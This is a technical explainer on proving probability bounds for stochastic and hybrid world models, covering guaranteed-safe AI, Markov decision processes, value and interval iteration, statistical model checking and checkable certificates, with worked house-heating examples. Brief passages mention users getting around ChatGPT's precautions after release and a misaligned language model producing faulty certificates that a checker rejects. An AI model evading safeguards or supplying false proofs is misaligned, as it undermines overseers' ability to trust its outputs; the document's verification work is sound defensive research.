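# Proving Probability Bounds over Stochastic and Hybrid World Models

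## The claim to be proved and the models it refers to

Probabilistic safety verification is a field between control theory and computer science. Researchers write a mathematical model of an environment that involves chance, add the rule by which a system acts there, and try to prove that the probability of a bad outcome stays below a stated number. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) lists applications of these models including air traffic, energy networks, robotic manufacturing and biological systems. AI safety researchers have adopted the same methods because such a proof would give the operator of an AI system an upper bound on its risk before the system goes into service.

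AI systems can now solve almost every competition problem that people have set in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs for 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark built from a North American university contest, and *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several rival provers that solve all 672. But nobody can give one of these provers the software that steers a delivery robot and get back a proof that the robot will cause harm on fewer than one in ten thousand trips. Part of the obstacle is that contest problems are already stated formally, while for the robot somebody must first decide how to model its surroundings, which outcomes count as harm and over what length of time to count them.

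### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes research on "guaranteed safe" AI systems, which come with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the environment responds to the system's actions. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that produces evidence, ideally an auditable proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

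In their formal definition, the specification is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm, to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. They would like society to settle that range by collective deliberation. The AI system may remain a black box, but the world model may not, because without one a verifier can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs, and whether a motor command injures somebody depends on what happens after the output.

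Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Most of the lower levels are increasingly thorough tests. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier still works through cases but has a formula for how much of the space it has covered after a finite running time. Level 9 requires a sound bound, which is a number proved to be at least the true probability of harm in the model. A proof that this probability is zero also counts as level 9. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read and check themselves.

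### Why a test score is a different kind of number

A test score is an average over the cases tested. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes the usual evaluation of an AI model as sampling its answers to a finite set of questions. A failure in the sample is good evidence of a problem, but a clean sample gives very little confidence about prompts outside the set. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

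A larger sample can support a tighter bound on the failure rate, but only for conditions like those of the trials. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in ten thousand, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without trouble. That record supports a low failure rate only until other drivers get used to the car and start to drive more aggressively around it.

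A verifier also faces a logical limit if it can run an agent but not look inside it, and tries fewer contexts than the agent can meet. The argument in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) takes a safe agent and makes its behaviour unsafe in a context the verifier never tried. The verifier observes the same behaviour from both agents and cannot tell them apart, so it would have to try every context before it could conclude that an agent is safe. This argument does not apply to a verifier that reads the agent's description (for a language model, its architecture and weights). The paper places a bounded version of that verifier's task in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly in an enormous amount of time.

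The argument is about absolute safety, and it is weaker if safety only requires keeping the probability of harm below a threshold. One untried context adds little to that probability if the environment almost never leads there. But we still need a world model to know how often it does.

### States, policies and four kinds of model

A heated house illustrates most of the definitions. The *state* is everything the model tracks, here the indoor temperature and whether the boiler is running. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "turn the boiler on below 18 degrees". A neural network with billions of weights can also be a policy. Other literatures call a policy a controller, strategy or scheduler.

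Some policies depend on the whole past as well as the present, so modellers include the relevant past in the state. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) do this for language models that use software tools. They replace the full session transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files or is inside a protected directory. Their analysis assumes that, given these facts and the next action, the rest of the transcript does not help predict what happens next.

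A *Markov chain* is a random process whose next state depends only on the present state. In Snakes and Ladders, for example, the odds of landing on each square depend only on where the counter is now. The model is a table of probabilities $P(s' \mid s)$, one for each present state $s$ and next state $s'$. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds an action $a$ at each step, so the table becomes $P(s' \mid s, a)$. A household that decides every evening whether to leave the heating on overnight faces an MDP, because the odds of a cold house in the morning depend on its decision. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, and the probability of harm from a given start is then a single number.

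Temperature does not move in steps, however. A *stochastic differential equation* (SDE) describes continuous motion as a predictable drift plus random noise:

$$dx_t = f(x_t)\,dt + g(x_t)\,dW_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $f$ is the drift, $W$ is a standard model of continuous random jitter and $g$ sets its strength. In a house with the boiler off, $f$ describes how the indoor temperature drifts towards the outdoor temperature, while draughts and opened doors cause the jitter.

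A *stochastic hybrid model* combines such motion with jumps. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Xia and Cosner, 2026) uses a dribbled ball as an example. An SDE governs the state between contacts. At each contact the state jumps to a new random value, and the controller can influence the motion only then. *Uncertainty propagation of stochastic hybrid systems* (2024) separates jumps that occur when the state enters a particular region from jumps that occur at random times. A thermostat that switches on at 18 degrees makes the first kind of jump, while a boiler that breaks down makes the second, and the risk of a breakdown may depend on the state.

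### The claim as a formula

The *harm event* is the formally defined set of outcomes whose probability the proof must bound, such as those in which the water pipes freeze. The *horizon* is the period over which harm counts, such as one winter. Baheri and Wei treat harm as irreversible, so the model can never leave a harmful state. Their example is a deleted database.

With $I$ for the set of admissible starting states, $\pi$ for the policy, $H$ for the harmful states and $T$ for the horizon, the claim reads:

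$$\text{for every } s_0 \in I:\quad \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s_0}\big[\,s_t \in H \text{ for some } t \le T\,\big] \;\le\; p$$

The words "for every" stand outside the probability, so the bound must hold for each starting state separately. An average over starting states could hide one very dangerous state among many harmless ones. Dalrymple's thesis therefore requires a guarantee over an infinite family of plausible initial conditions, which no finite set of tests can fully cover.

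The time horizon matters just as much. If a policy carries a risk of one in a million in each hour, the accumulated risk reaches one in ten thousand after about 100 hours and close to 0.9 per cent after a year, and over unlimited time harm is certain. A useful bound over an unlimited horizon therefore needs a reason why the risk dies away. In Xia and Cosner's problem, the reason is that the system can reach a target. The claim is that, from every admissible start, the probability of reaching the target before entering the unsafe set is at least a prescribed value.

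A sound bound on the probability is enough to establish the claim. No algorithm can compute the exact probability in every case. *SReach* (2014), which presents a verification tool for stochastic hybrid systems, notes that the general problem of finding the probability of reaching a given set of states is undecidable. Suppose the true probability is one in a million and the threshold is one in ten thousand. A proof that the probability is at most one in a hundred thousand establishes the claim. If the best proof only gives a bound of one in a thousand, the claim stays unproved, even though the policy is just as safe.

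### Harm that doing nothing would have avoided

The formula above charges the policy with every harm that occurs, including harm it had no part in. Dalrymple's thesis offers a version that compares two runs of the same world model, one with the AI controller in charge and one in which it does nothing. In simplified notation:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\omega}\big[\text{some person } v \text{ comes to harm under } \mathrm{AI}(\omega) \text{ but not under } \mathrm{DoNothing}(\omega)\big] \;<\; 10^{-4}$$

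The symbol $\omega$ stands for one complete assignment of values to everything unknown, including the weather, the breakdowns and every random draw. Both runs use the same $\omega$. If a power cut would have frozen the pipes and injured a resident whatever the controller did, that injury is not counted. The test applies to each person separately, so a controller cannot offset an injury to one resident by preventing an injury to another.

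For this version, the world model must contain more than a table of probabilities. Suppose a person comes to harm with probability one half if the AI acts and one half if it does nothing. If the same coin toss decides both runs, the AI never causes harm that inaction would have avoided, so the counterfactual probability is zero. With two independent tosses it is one quarter, and if the outcomes are always opposite it is one half. The probability of harm in each run taken alone is the same in all three cases, so the modeller must also specify how the outcomes of the two runs are related, which requires a causal model. When the plain risk is small, it is easier to bound that instead. Counterfactual harm is always part of total harm, so any bound on the plain probability also bounds the counterfactual one.

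Inaction is a debatable baseline because a controller that never acts passes the test perfectly, even where somebody relied on it to act. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a different definition, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level of well-being and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. The default depends on context and could be set so that neglect counts as harm. They call the definition a starting point and expect it to be hard to apply in a complex model. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of ARIA's programme, still gives a bound relative to a do-nothing counterfactual as an example, although the programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity.

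### Chance and nondeterminism

Some unknowns come with probabilities and some do not. The roll of a die does, and with enough records so does the failure rate of a boiler. Whether a particular resident will leave a window open in January is another matter. Computer scientists call an unknown of the latter sort *nondeterminism*. The model lists the possibilities without weighing them, and the proof must hold for each one. If $\sigma$ stands for a way of resolving all such choices, the claim becomes:

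$$\text{for every } s_0 \in I \text{ and every } \sigma:\quad \Pr\nolimits^{\pi,\sigma}_{s_0}\big[\,s_t \in H \text{ for some } t \le T\,\big] \;\le\; p$$

Replacing a nondeterministic choice with a guessed probability can hide a serious risk. Suppose the pipes freeze with probability 1 in 50 if the window is open and 1 in 100,000 if it is shut. If a modeller guesses that residents leave it open one winter in a thousand, the overall risk is about 3 in 100,000, well below the threshold of 1 in 10,000. But that result depends on the guess, and in a house where the window is open the risk is 200 times the threshold. If the window is treated as nondeterministic, the proof must cover the open case, so the lowest bound it can establish is 1 in 50. Dalrymple gives a more basic reason for keeping nondeterminism separate from probability, which is that some spaces of possibilities have no natural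 probability measure. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism for human behaviour in particular, because an accurate predictive model of a person would be too complex for anyone to audit.

A risk bound can be proved even when the policy is unknown. Baheri and Wei place a filter between a language model and its tools, and bound the risk for every controller that makes only permitted calls, including one that always picks the most dangerous call allowed. The controller's choices may depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on future random outcomes. An operator can then replace one language model with another and keep the same bound, provided that the environment responds to a given call in the same way whichever model issues it. The bound is conservative because it reflects the worst permitted controller, so a well-behaved model may lose actions that it would have used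 safely.

### Certificates and checkers

A *certificate* is data that let a simple program, the *checker*, confirm a result without repeating the search that found it. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is composite, because multiplying them gives 8,051. Finding the factors of a very large number can be infeasible for any computer, but multiplying them is easy, and the check does not depend on who found them or how. For a bound on the probability of harm, the certificate is often a function that assigns a number to every state, together with a list of inequalities that the function must satisfy. Each inequality is a *proof obligation*, and a theorem guarantees that the bound holds if all of them do.

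This division of labour lets people use AI systems they do not trust. The search may rely on a neural network, guesswork or a misaligned language model. If the result is wrong, it fails an inequality, the checker rejects it, and some computing time is wasted. A better certificate may still exist, so a rejection does not show that the policy is dangerous. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that the check is indispensable because a certificate in the form of a trained neural network contains approximation errors and carries no guarantee until somebody verifies it.

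The checker, by contrast, has to be right, so it should be small. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check formal proofs. They consider level 9 good enough when a formal proof exists, because people can read this short checker instead of the proof. Ammann expects that, as AI takes over more of the search, trust will depend on the specification and the assumptions around it, which people will still have to audit carefully.

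## Computing the probability of harm in finite models

A certificate can only confirm a bound that somebody has already found. If the world model has finitely many states, software can find a bound automatically by probabilistic model checking. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace this technique to algorithms from the 1980s for checking programs that make random choices. Engineers have since applied it to safety-critical systems such as airbags. They checked two airbag designs against the safety standards and found the precise causes of the violations.

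### From a model file to a set of equations

The user writes a model and a property. PRISM and Storm are two widely used model checkers. The following model of a heated house in winter is written in PRISM's language, which Storm also accepts.

```
mdp
module house
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 working, 1 broken, 2 frozen, 3 spring
  [week]    s=0  -> 0.8:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [repair]  s=1  -> 0.8:(s'=0) + 0.2:(s'=2);
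  [heaters] s=1  -> 0.7:(s'=3) + 0.3:(s'=2);
  [end]     s>=2 -> true;
endmodule
label "harm" = s=2;
```

Each line with an arrow describes an action. In a week with a working boiler, nothing changes with probability 0.8, the boiler breaks with probability 0.1, and spring arrives with probability 0.1. Once the boiler is broken, the household can have it repaired, which succeeds with probability 0.8, or rely on electric heaters for the rest of the winter, which succeeds with probability 0.7. If the chosen remedy fails, the pipes freeze. Real boilers are much safer, but these round numbers keep the arithmetic short.

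The usual language for properties is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). In PCTL, the claim that harm has a probability of at most one in ten thousand reads

$$P_{\le 0.0001}\,[\,F\ \text{harm}\,]$$

where $F$ means "at some point in the future". Writing $F^{\le 20}$ instead limits the horizon to 20 steps. Another operator, "until", can express Xia and Cosner's claim that a system reaches its target before it enters the unsafe set. Properties can also contain other properties. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, give the example that a system must, with probability 1, reach within $n$ steps a state from which the probability of ever becoming unsafe is below $10^{-9}$. In an MDP, the property has to hold for every policy.

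Some harms depend on the order of several events, such as a door that opens twice with no alarm in between. For these, the model checker adds an automaton to the state to track what has happened so far, so the problem is again to compute the probability of reaching a set of states. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives the complexity as polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the size of the formula, so a shorter formula for harm can greatly reduce the computation.

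Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, describe the steps that follow. Storm expands the model file into a full table of states and transitions, simplifies the table and solves a set of Bellman equations, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let $x(s)$ be the probability of ever reaching a harmful state from state $s$. In a Markov chain,

$$x(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in H \\ 0 & \text{if no path leads from } s \text{ to } H \\ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, x(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

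In the last line, the risk now is the average of the risks one step later. A graph search finds the states in the second line without any arithmetic. These states need their own line because a harmless state that the system never leaves would otherwise only have to satisfy $x = x$, which is true of any number.

In an MDP, the worst case takes the most dangerous action in each state, so the last line becomes

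$$x(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, x(s')$$

For the house, this gives two equations:

$$x(\text{working}) = 0.8\,x(\text{working}) + 0.1\,x(\text{broken})$$

$$x(\text{broken}) = \max\{\,0.2 + 0.8\,x(\text{working}),\ 0.3\,\}$$

The solution is 1/6 for a working boiler and 1/3 for a broken one. Repairing the boiler is more dangerous than using the heaters, even though repair fails less often, because a repaired boiler can break again before spring.

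An operator needs the maximum when the policy is unknown or may change, as with the interchangeable language models in Baheri and Wei's work. If the policy is fixed, the model checker can look up its action in each state and solve the simpler equations for a Markov chain. This also works when the policy is a neural network, which has to be run only once per state.

### Three ways to solve the equations

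*Value iteration* starts with a value of 1 for harmful states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand side of the equations to get new ones. In the house, the first round gives 0.3 for a broken boiler and 0 for a working one. The second round raises the value for a working boiler to 0.03, and the third raises it to 0.054. For the first ten rounds, the heaters appear to be the worse choice. In the eleventh, the value for repair reaches about 0.304 and exceeds the value for the heaters. After that, the value for a broken boiler climbs towards 1/3 and the value for a working one towards 1/6.

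After $k$ rounds of value iteration, the value is exactly the maximum probability of harm within $k$ steps. The number of rounds needed for a finite horizon is therefore known in advance, and deciding when to stop is a problem only when the horizon is unlimited.

*Policy iteration* starts with any policy, solves the equations of the resulting Markov chain, and switches actions in each state where another action would give a higher value. It repeats this until no switch raises a value. Starting with the heaters, the values are 0.3 for a broken boiler and 0.15 for a working one. Repair gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.32 for a broken boiler, which is more than 0.3, so the algorithm switches to repair. Solving again gives 1/3 and 1/6, and the algorithm stops because no switch raises either value. It always stops because each switch produces a strictly worse policy for the household, and there are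 only finitely many policies.

*Linear programming* replaces each maximum by one inequality per action and looks for the smallest numbers that satisfy them all:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{minimise}\quad & x(\text{working}) + x(\text{broken}) \\ \text{subject to}\quad & x(\text{working}) \ge 0.8\,x(\text{working}) + 0.1\,x(\text{broken}) \\ & x(\text{broken}) \ge 0.2 + 0.8\,x(\text{working}) \\ & x(\text{broken}) \ge 0.3 \end{aligned}$$

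The minimizing values are again 1/3 and 1/6. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues write in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* that linear programming is the only known method whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. Value iteration and policy iteration can both take exponential time in the worst case.

In practice the order is nearly reversed. Hartmanns and colleagues ran the algorithms on 80 test problems, with 16 GB of memory and a 15-minute limit for each. Plain value iteration in Storm gave 74 correct answers, while Gurobi, the most successful linear programming solver, gave 47 at its default settings. But value iteration also gave five wrong answers, and Gurobi gave only one.

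### How value iteration can miss almost all the risk

Most of those wrong answers come from the stopping rule. Model checkers traditionally stop when a round changes no value by more than a small tolerance, often $10^{-6}$. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that this tolerance has, in general, no formal relation to the distance from the true answer.

Suppose a system stays in its present state with probability $1-2d$ at each step, and moves to harm or to permanent safety with probability $d$ each. The two exits are equally likely and the system takes one of them sooner or later, so the true probability of harm is 0.5. Let $d = 4 \times 10^{-7}$. Value iteration starts at 0, and the first round gives

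$$(1-2d)\cdot 0 + d = 4 \times 10^{-7}$$

The change is smaller than $10^{-6}$, so the algorithm stops and reports a risk of 4 in 10 million, which would easily pass a threshold of one in ten thousand. Some model checkers instead measure the change relative to the current value. This helps, but not enough, because the algorithm still stops after about 735,000 rounds and reports 0.22.

Value iteration approaches the probability of harm from below, so stopping it early gives a lower bound on that probability, but a safety claim needs an upper bound.

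Haddad and Monmege drew attention to the problem in 2014. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues tested a small example from Haddad and Monmege, with 41 states and a true answer of 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943 and another model checker, MRMC, returned 0. On 294 standard benchmark problems, 67 of PRISM's results were off by more than $10^{-6}$, but none by more than $10^{-2}$, so the usual stopping rule caused much smaller errors on ordinary problems than on the constructed one. Baier, Klein and colleagues also came across a serious failure by accident in a simplified model of a software error handler, where value iteration gave 0.33 instead of about 0.69.

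The other two methods are exact in theory, but their usual implementations are not. Linear programming solvers allow small violations of the constraints, and policy iteration can miss an improvement if it evaluates the current policy only approximately. Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of models to expose these errors, in which the system must move along a chain of $n$ states and often falls back to the start. The maximum probability of reaching the end is 2/3 and the minimum is 1/3. At its default settings, Gurobi was correct up to $n = 18$, but for longer chains it gave about 1/2 for both.

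### Closing in from both sides

*Interval iteration* runs value iteration twice at once, with one run rising from 0 and the other falling from 1. The true probability always lies between them, so the algorithm can stop when the gap is small enough, and the upper value is a sound bound at every round. In the example above, the first round gives an interval from 0.0000004 to 0.9999996, which is clearly too wide for the algorithm to stop.

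Narrowing the gap to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which puts the midpoint within $10^{-6}$ of the true probability, takes more than 16 million rounds here. A user who only wants to know whether the risk is below one in ten thousand can stop after about 250 rounds, when the lower value exceeds that threshold, because the risk must then exceed it too.

In an MDP, the upper run can get stuck. Suppose the household could also leave the boiler broken for another week, at no risk. The equation for that action is $x(\text{broken}) \ge x(\text{broken})$, which the starting value of 1 already satisfies, so the upper value never falls. Model checkers therefore first look for groups of states in which a policy could stay forever, and merge each group into a single state. This takes extra memory and is easy to get wrong. On the 80 test problems of Hartmanns and colleagues, Storm's interval iteration gave no wrong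 answers, but a second model checker, mcsta, gave 12. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute these errors at least partly to bugs in the merging step.

*Sound value iteration*, from a 2018 paper of that name, also tracks the probability that a run is still undecided. In the example with two exits, one round gives a probability $d$ of harm so far and $1-2d$ of being undecided. An undecided run is back where it started, so the total probability of harm $x$ satisfies $x = d + (1-2d)x$, which gives the exact answer of 0.5 after one round. Larger models rarely give an exact answer this easily, but the same reasoning gives upper and lower bounds that often converge much faster.

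*Optimistic value iteration*, proposed by Hartmanns and Kaminski, first runs ordinary value iteration, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and applies the equations to the guess. The guess is a true upper bound if no value rises. If the values rise, the guess was too low, and the algorithm returns to ordinary value iteration with a smaller tolerance. In the example, the first result is $4 \times 10^{-7}$ and a plausible guess is $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$. One round raises the guess to about $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, so the algorithm rejects it and continues.

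Guaranteeing sound results takes little extra computation. In Storm, interval iteration and optimistic value iteration each solved 77 of the 80 problems with no wrong answers. Rounding errors and programming mistakes can still make a result wrong, which is one reason to ask for a certificate as well. Exact fractions would avoid the rounding errors, but Storm's exact variant of value iteration solved only 25 problems in the time allowed.

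### Events that can happen at any moment

A *continuous-time Markov chain* models events that can happen at any time, such as a boiler breaking down. Each transition has a rate, and the waiting time until the next event follows an exponential distribution. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that safety engineers often prefer this kind of model when they want the rate of failure over a given period. Continuous stochastic logic, the property language for these models, extends PCTL with real-valued time limits.

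To compute the probability of harm by a deadline, model checkers commonly use *uniformisation*, which turns the chain into one with discrete steps that happen at the ticks of a random clock. Suppose a working boiler breaks at a rate of 0.1 per week. While it is broken, it is repaired at a rate of 1.8 per week and the pipes freeze at a rate of 0.2 per week. The total rate of leaving a state is then 0.1 for "working" and 2 for "broken". The clock's rate must be at least the larger of these, so we can use a clock that ticks at random moments, twice a week on average. At each tick, a working boiler breaks with probability 0.1/2 = 0.05 and otherwise keeps working. If the boiler is broken, it is repaired with probability 0.9 and the pipes freeze with probability 0.1.

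The number of ticks in a period $t$ follows a Poisson distribution. With $\Lambda$ for the rate of the clock and $x_k$ for the probability of harm within $k$ ticks, which value iteration supplies exactly, the result is

$$\Pr[\text{harm by time } t] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} e^{-\Lambda t}\frac{(\Lambda t)^k}{k!}\; x_k$$

For one week, starting with a working boiler, the sum looks like this:

| Ticks in the week | Probability of that many ticks | Probability of harm within them | Product |
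|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.4060 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2707 | 0.0050 | 0.00135 |
| 3 | 0.1804 | 0.0098 | 0.00176 |
| 4 | 0.0902 | 0.0145 | 0.00131 |
| 5 | 0.0361 | 0.0192 | 0.00069 |
| 6 | 0.0120 | 0.0239 | 0.00029 |
| 7 | 0.0034 | 0.0286 | 0.00010 |
| 8 | 0.0009 | 0.0332 | 0.00003 |
| More than 8 | 0.0002 | at most 1 | at most 0.00024 |

The probability of frozen pipes within the week is thus between 0.0055 and 0.0058. The upper figure is a sound bound because the last row counts every run with more than eight ticks as harmful. Adding more rows narrows the interval. Over an unlimited horizon, the timing no longer matters, and the Bellman equations for the discrete chain are enough.

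### State explosion and the reach of current tools

All these algorithms need a value for every state, and the number of states grows very quickly with the detail of the model. Volk and colleagues illustrate this with a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90 states, while the full game, with four kinds and four pieces of each, has about 22,500. Most of the growth comes from the fruit, since two kinds with zero to two pieces left of each allow 9 combinations, and four kinds with zero to four pieces left of each allow 625.

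Each new variable multiplies the number of states, a problem researchers call *state explosion*. A building with 20 rooms and ten temperature levels per room has $10^{20}$ states, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take 800 million terabytes. Baheri and Wei keep the number of states manageable by reducing an agent's transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, since 20 such facts give only about a million states.

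The size of model that an ordinary computer can handle depends mostly on memory. If each state has ten transitions and each transition takes 16 bytes, then 16 GB is full at about 100 million states. Symbolic methods can handle larger models by storing regular patterns once in a compressed diagram. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a study of the Bluetooth protocol that analysed models with more than $10^{10}$ states in this way. But the compression depends on regularity, and a neural network policy may have little of it.

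The developers of these tools compare them in a friendly competition called QComp. The first edition, in 2019, ran nine tools on 100 problems. The 2020 edition sorted tools by the strength of their guarantees. Budde and colleagues report that four of the nine entered the track that required a relative error of at most $10^{-6}$ on every answer, and that only Storm entered the track for exact answers. By 2023 the organisers regarded tool support for basic questions about Markov chains and MDPs as mature. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, therefore turned to harder problems, with 19 tools in ten categories. They describe tool support as still in its infancy for one of these categories, MDPs in which the policy cannot see the full state, which is the normal situation for a robot or a software agent.

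### Simulating instead of solving

*Statistical model checking* simulates many runs of the model and counts how many end in harm. It stores only the current state and the next one instead of a table of all states, so having $10^{20}$ states does not by itself make a model too large to check.

The difficulty is rare harm. If the true probability of harm is $p$, then $n$ independent runs are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below $p$, the user needs enough harmless runs to bring this down to 0.05:

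$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}$$

For a threshold of $10^{-4}$ this means about 30,000 runs, the same number as for trials in the real world, but a computer that simulates 1,000 runs a second finishes in half a minute. For $10^{-9}$ it means about 3 billion runs, or 35 days on the same computer. A single harmful run among them raises the requirement by more than half. Greater confidence requires relatively few extra runs. At the $10^{-4}$ threshold, 138,000 harmless runs are enough for 99.9999 per cent confidence. Even so, the result is statistical and does not count as a sound bound, because a sufficiently unlucky sample can make it false.

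*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) warns that many tools compute confidence intervals from the central limit theorem, which holds only approximately for a finite sample. The simplest such interval fails badly for rare events. If no run ends in harm, the estimate is exactly 0 with no margin of error, whether the sample had ten runs or ten million. A popular alternative, the Okamoto bound, is sound but requires more runs than necessary, about 184 million to estimate a probability to within $10^{-4}$ at 95 per cent confidence.

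Some tools reduce the number of runs needed by simulating a modified model in which failures are more common, then giving each run a lower weight to correct for the change. This can make very small probabilities practical to estimate, but someone has to find a modification that produces the right kinds of failure.

Simulation also requires a policy for making the decisions. In the house model, runs in which the household always chooses the heaters give a risk of 0.15 from a working boiler, but no number of these runs will reveal that the risk is 1/6 if the household always chooses repair. With one decision, there are only two fixed policies to try. A model with 50 separate yes-or-no decisions has about $10^{15}$ fixed policies, so a claim about every policy generally needs the equations.

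## Certificates for finite models

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) lists four sources of error in model checkers: programming bugs, algorithms and shortcuts that their designers wrongly believe to be sound, floating-point rounding, and faults in outside software such as commercial linear programming solvers.

Some of these errors are very hard to find by testing. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has a small omission that shows up on only one of 78 standard benchmark models.

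A certificate guards against such errors. For the probability of harm in an MDP, it can be just one number per state, which a checker can verify in a single pass over the model.

### The one-step test for upper bounds

Let $x$ be a list that assigns each state a number between 0 and 1. One Bellman step, which is the same as one round of value iteration, turns $x$ into a new list $B(x)$:

$$B(x)(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in H \\ \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, x(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

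If this step does not raise the number of any state, so that $B(x)(s) \le x(s)$ for every state $s$, then $x(s)$ is an upper bound on the probability of harm from $s$ under any policy.

Chatterjee and colleagues derive this rule from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which applies to monotone functions on certain ordered sets. Here the set consists of all possible lists, and one list is below another if it is no larger in any state. $B$ is monotone, meaning that raising some entries of $x$ never lowers an entry of $B(x)$, because averages and maxima never fall when their inputs rise. By the theorem, $B$ has a least fixed point, the lowest list with $B(x) = x$, and every list with $B(x) \le x$ lies on or above it. The maximum probability of harm is this least fixed point, so every list that passes the test is an upper bound.

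Value iteration shows this more concretely. Its starting list of 0s and 1s lies on or below any $x$ that passes the test. A Bellman step preserves this order and does not raise $x$, so every later list also lies on or below $x$. These lists give the maximum risk for each finite horizon, so $x$ bounds the risk for every finite horizon and therefore for an unlimited one. Optimistic value iteration uses the same test to confirm its guesses.

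### A worked example

Consider a machine that is working through a job. It starts in the state Normal, and it can end in Finished or Harm.

| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | run | Degraded 0.1, Finished 0.9 |
| Degraded | continue | Harm 0.05, Normal 0.95 |
| Degraded | repair | Harm 0.02, Normal 0.5, Degraded 0.48 |

Suppose somebody offers the certificate $x(\text{Normal}) = 0.006$ and $x(\text{Degraded}) = 0.06$, with 0 for Finished and 1 for Harm. The checker computes one sum for each action:

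$$\begin{aligned} \text{run:}\quad & 0.1 \times 0.06 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.006 \le 0.006 \\ \text{continue:}\quad & 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.006 = 0.0557 \le 0.06 \\ \text{repair:}\quad & 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.006 + 0.48 \times 0.06 = 0.0518 \le 0.06 \end{aligned}$$

All three pass, as do the two final states, which never change. The probability of harm from Normal is therefore at most 0.006 under every policy. The exact worst case, in which the machine always continues, is 1/181 (about 0.0055) from Normal and 10/181 (about 0.055) from Degraded. The certified bound is about 9 per cent too high, but still low enough to meet a threshold of one in a hundred.

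If the threshold were 0.0056, this certificate would be too loose, but a tighter one exists. The exact probabilities always pass the test because a Bellman step leaves them unchanged, so every true bound in a finite model has a certificate.

The checker rejects every false bound. With 0.005 for Normal and 0.05 for Degraded, for example, the sum for "continue" is 0.05475, which is more than 0.05. The checker also rejects some true bounds. If an engineer raises the number for Degraded from 0.06 to 0.5 and leaves Normal at 0.006, both numbers are still above the true probabilities, but the list fails because the sum for "run" is now 0.05, which is more than 0.006. Making one number more pessimistic can therefore invalidate a certificate, because its numbers must be consistent with each other.

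### Why lower bounds are harder

An engineer may also want to prove that the risk is at least some number, either to show that a design is unacceptable or to find out how loose an upper bound is. Reversing the inequality, to require $x(s) \le B(x)(s)$ in every state, is not enough to prove this. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, the reversed inequality guarantees only that $x$ is at most the greatest fixed point of $B$. A list with 1 for every state is always a fixed point, so the reversed test would accept it as a certificate that harm is certain, whatever the true risk.

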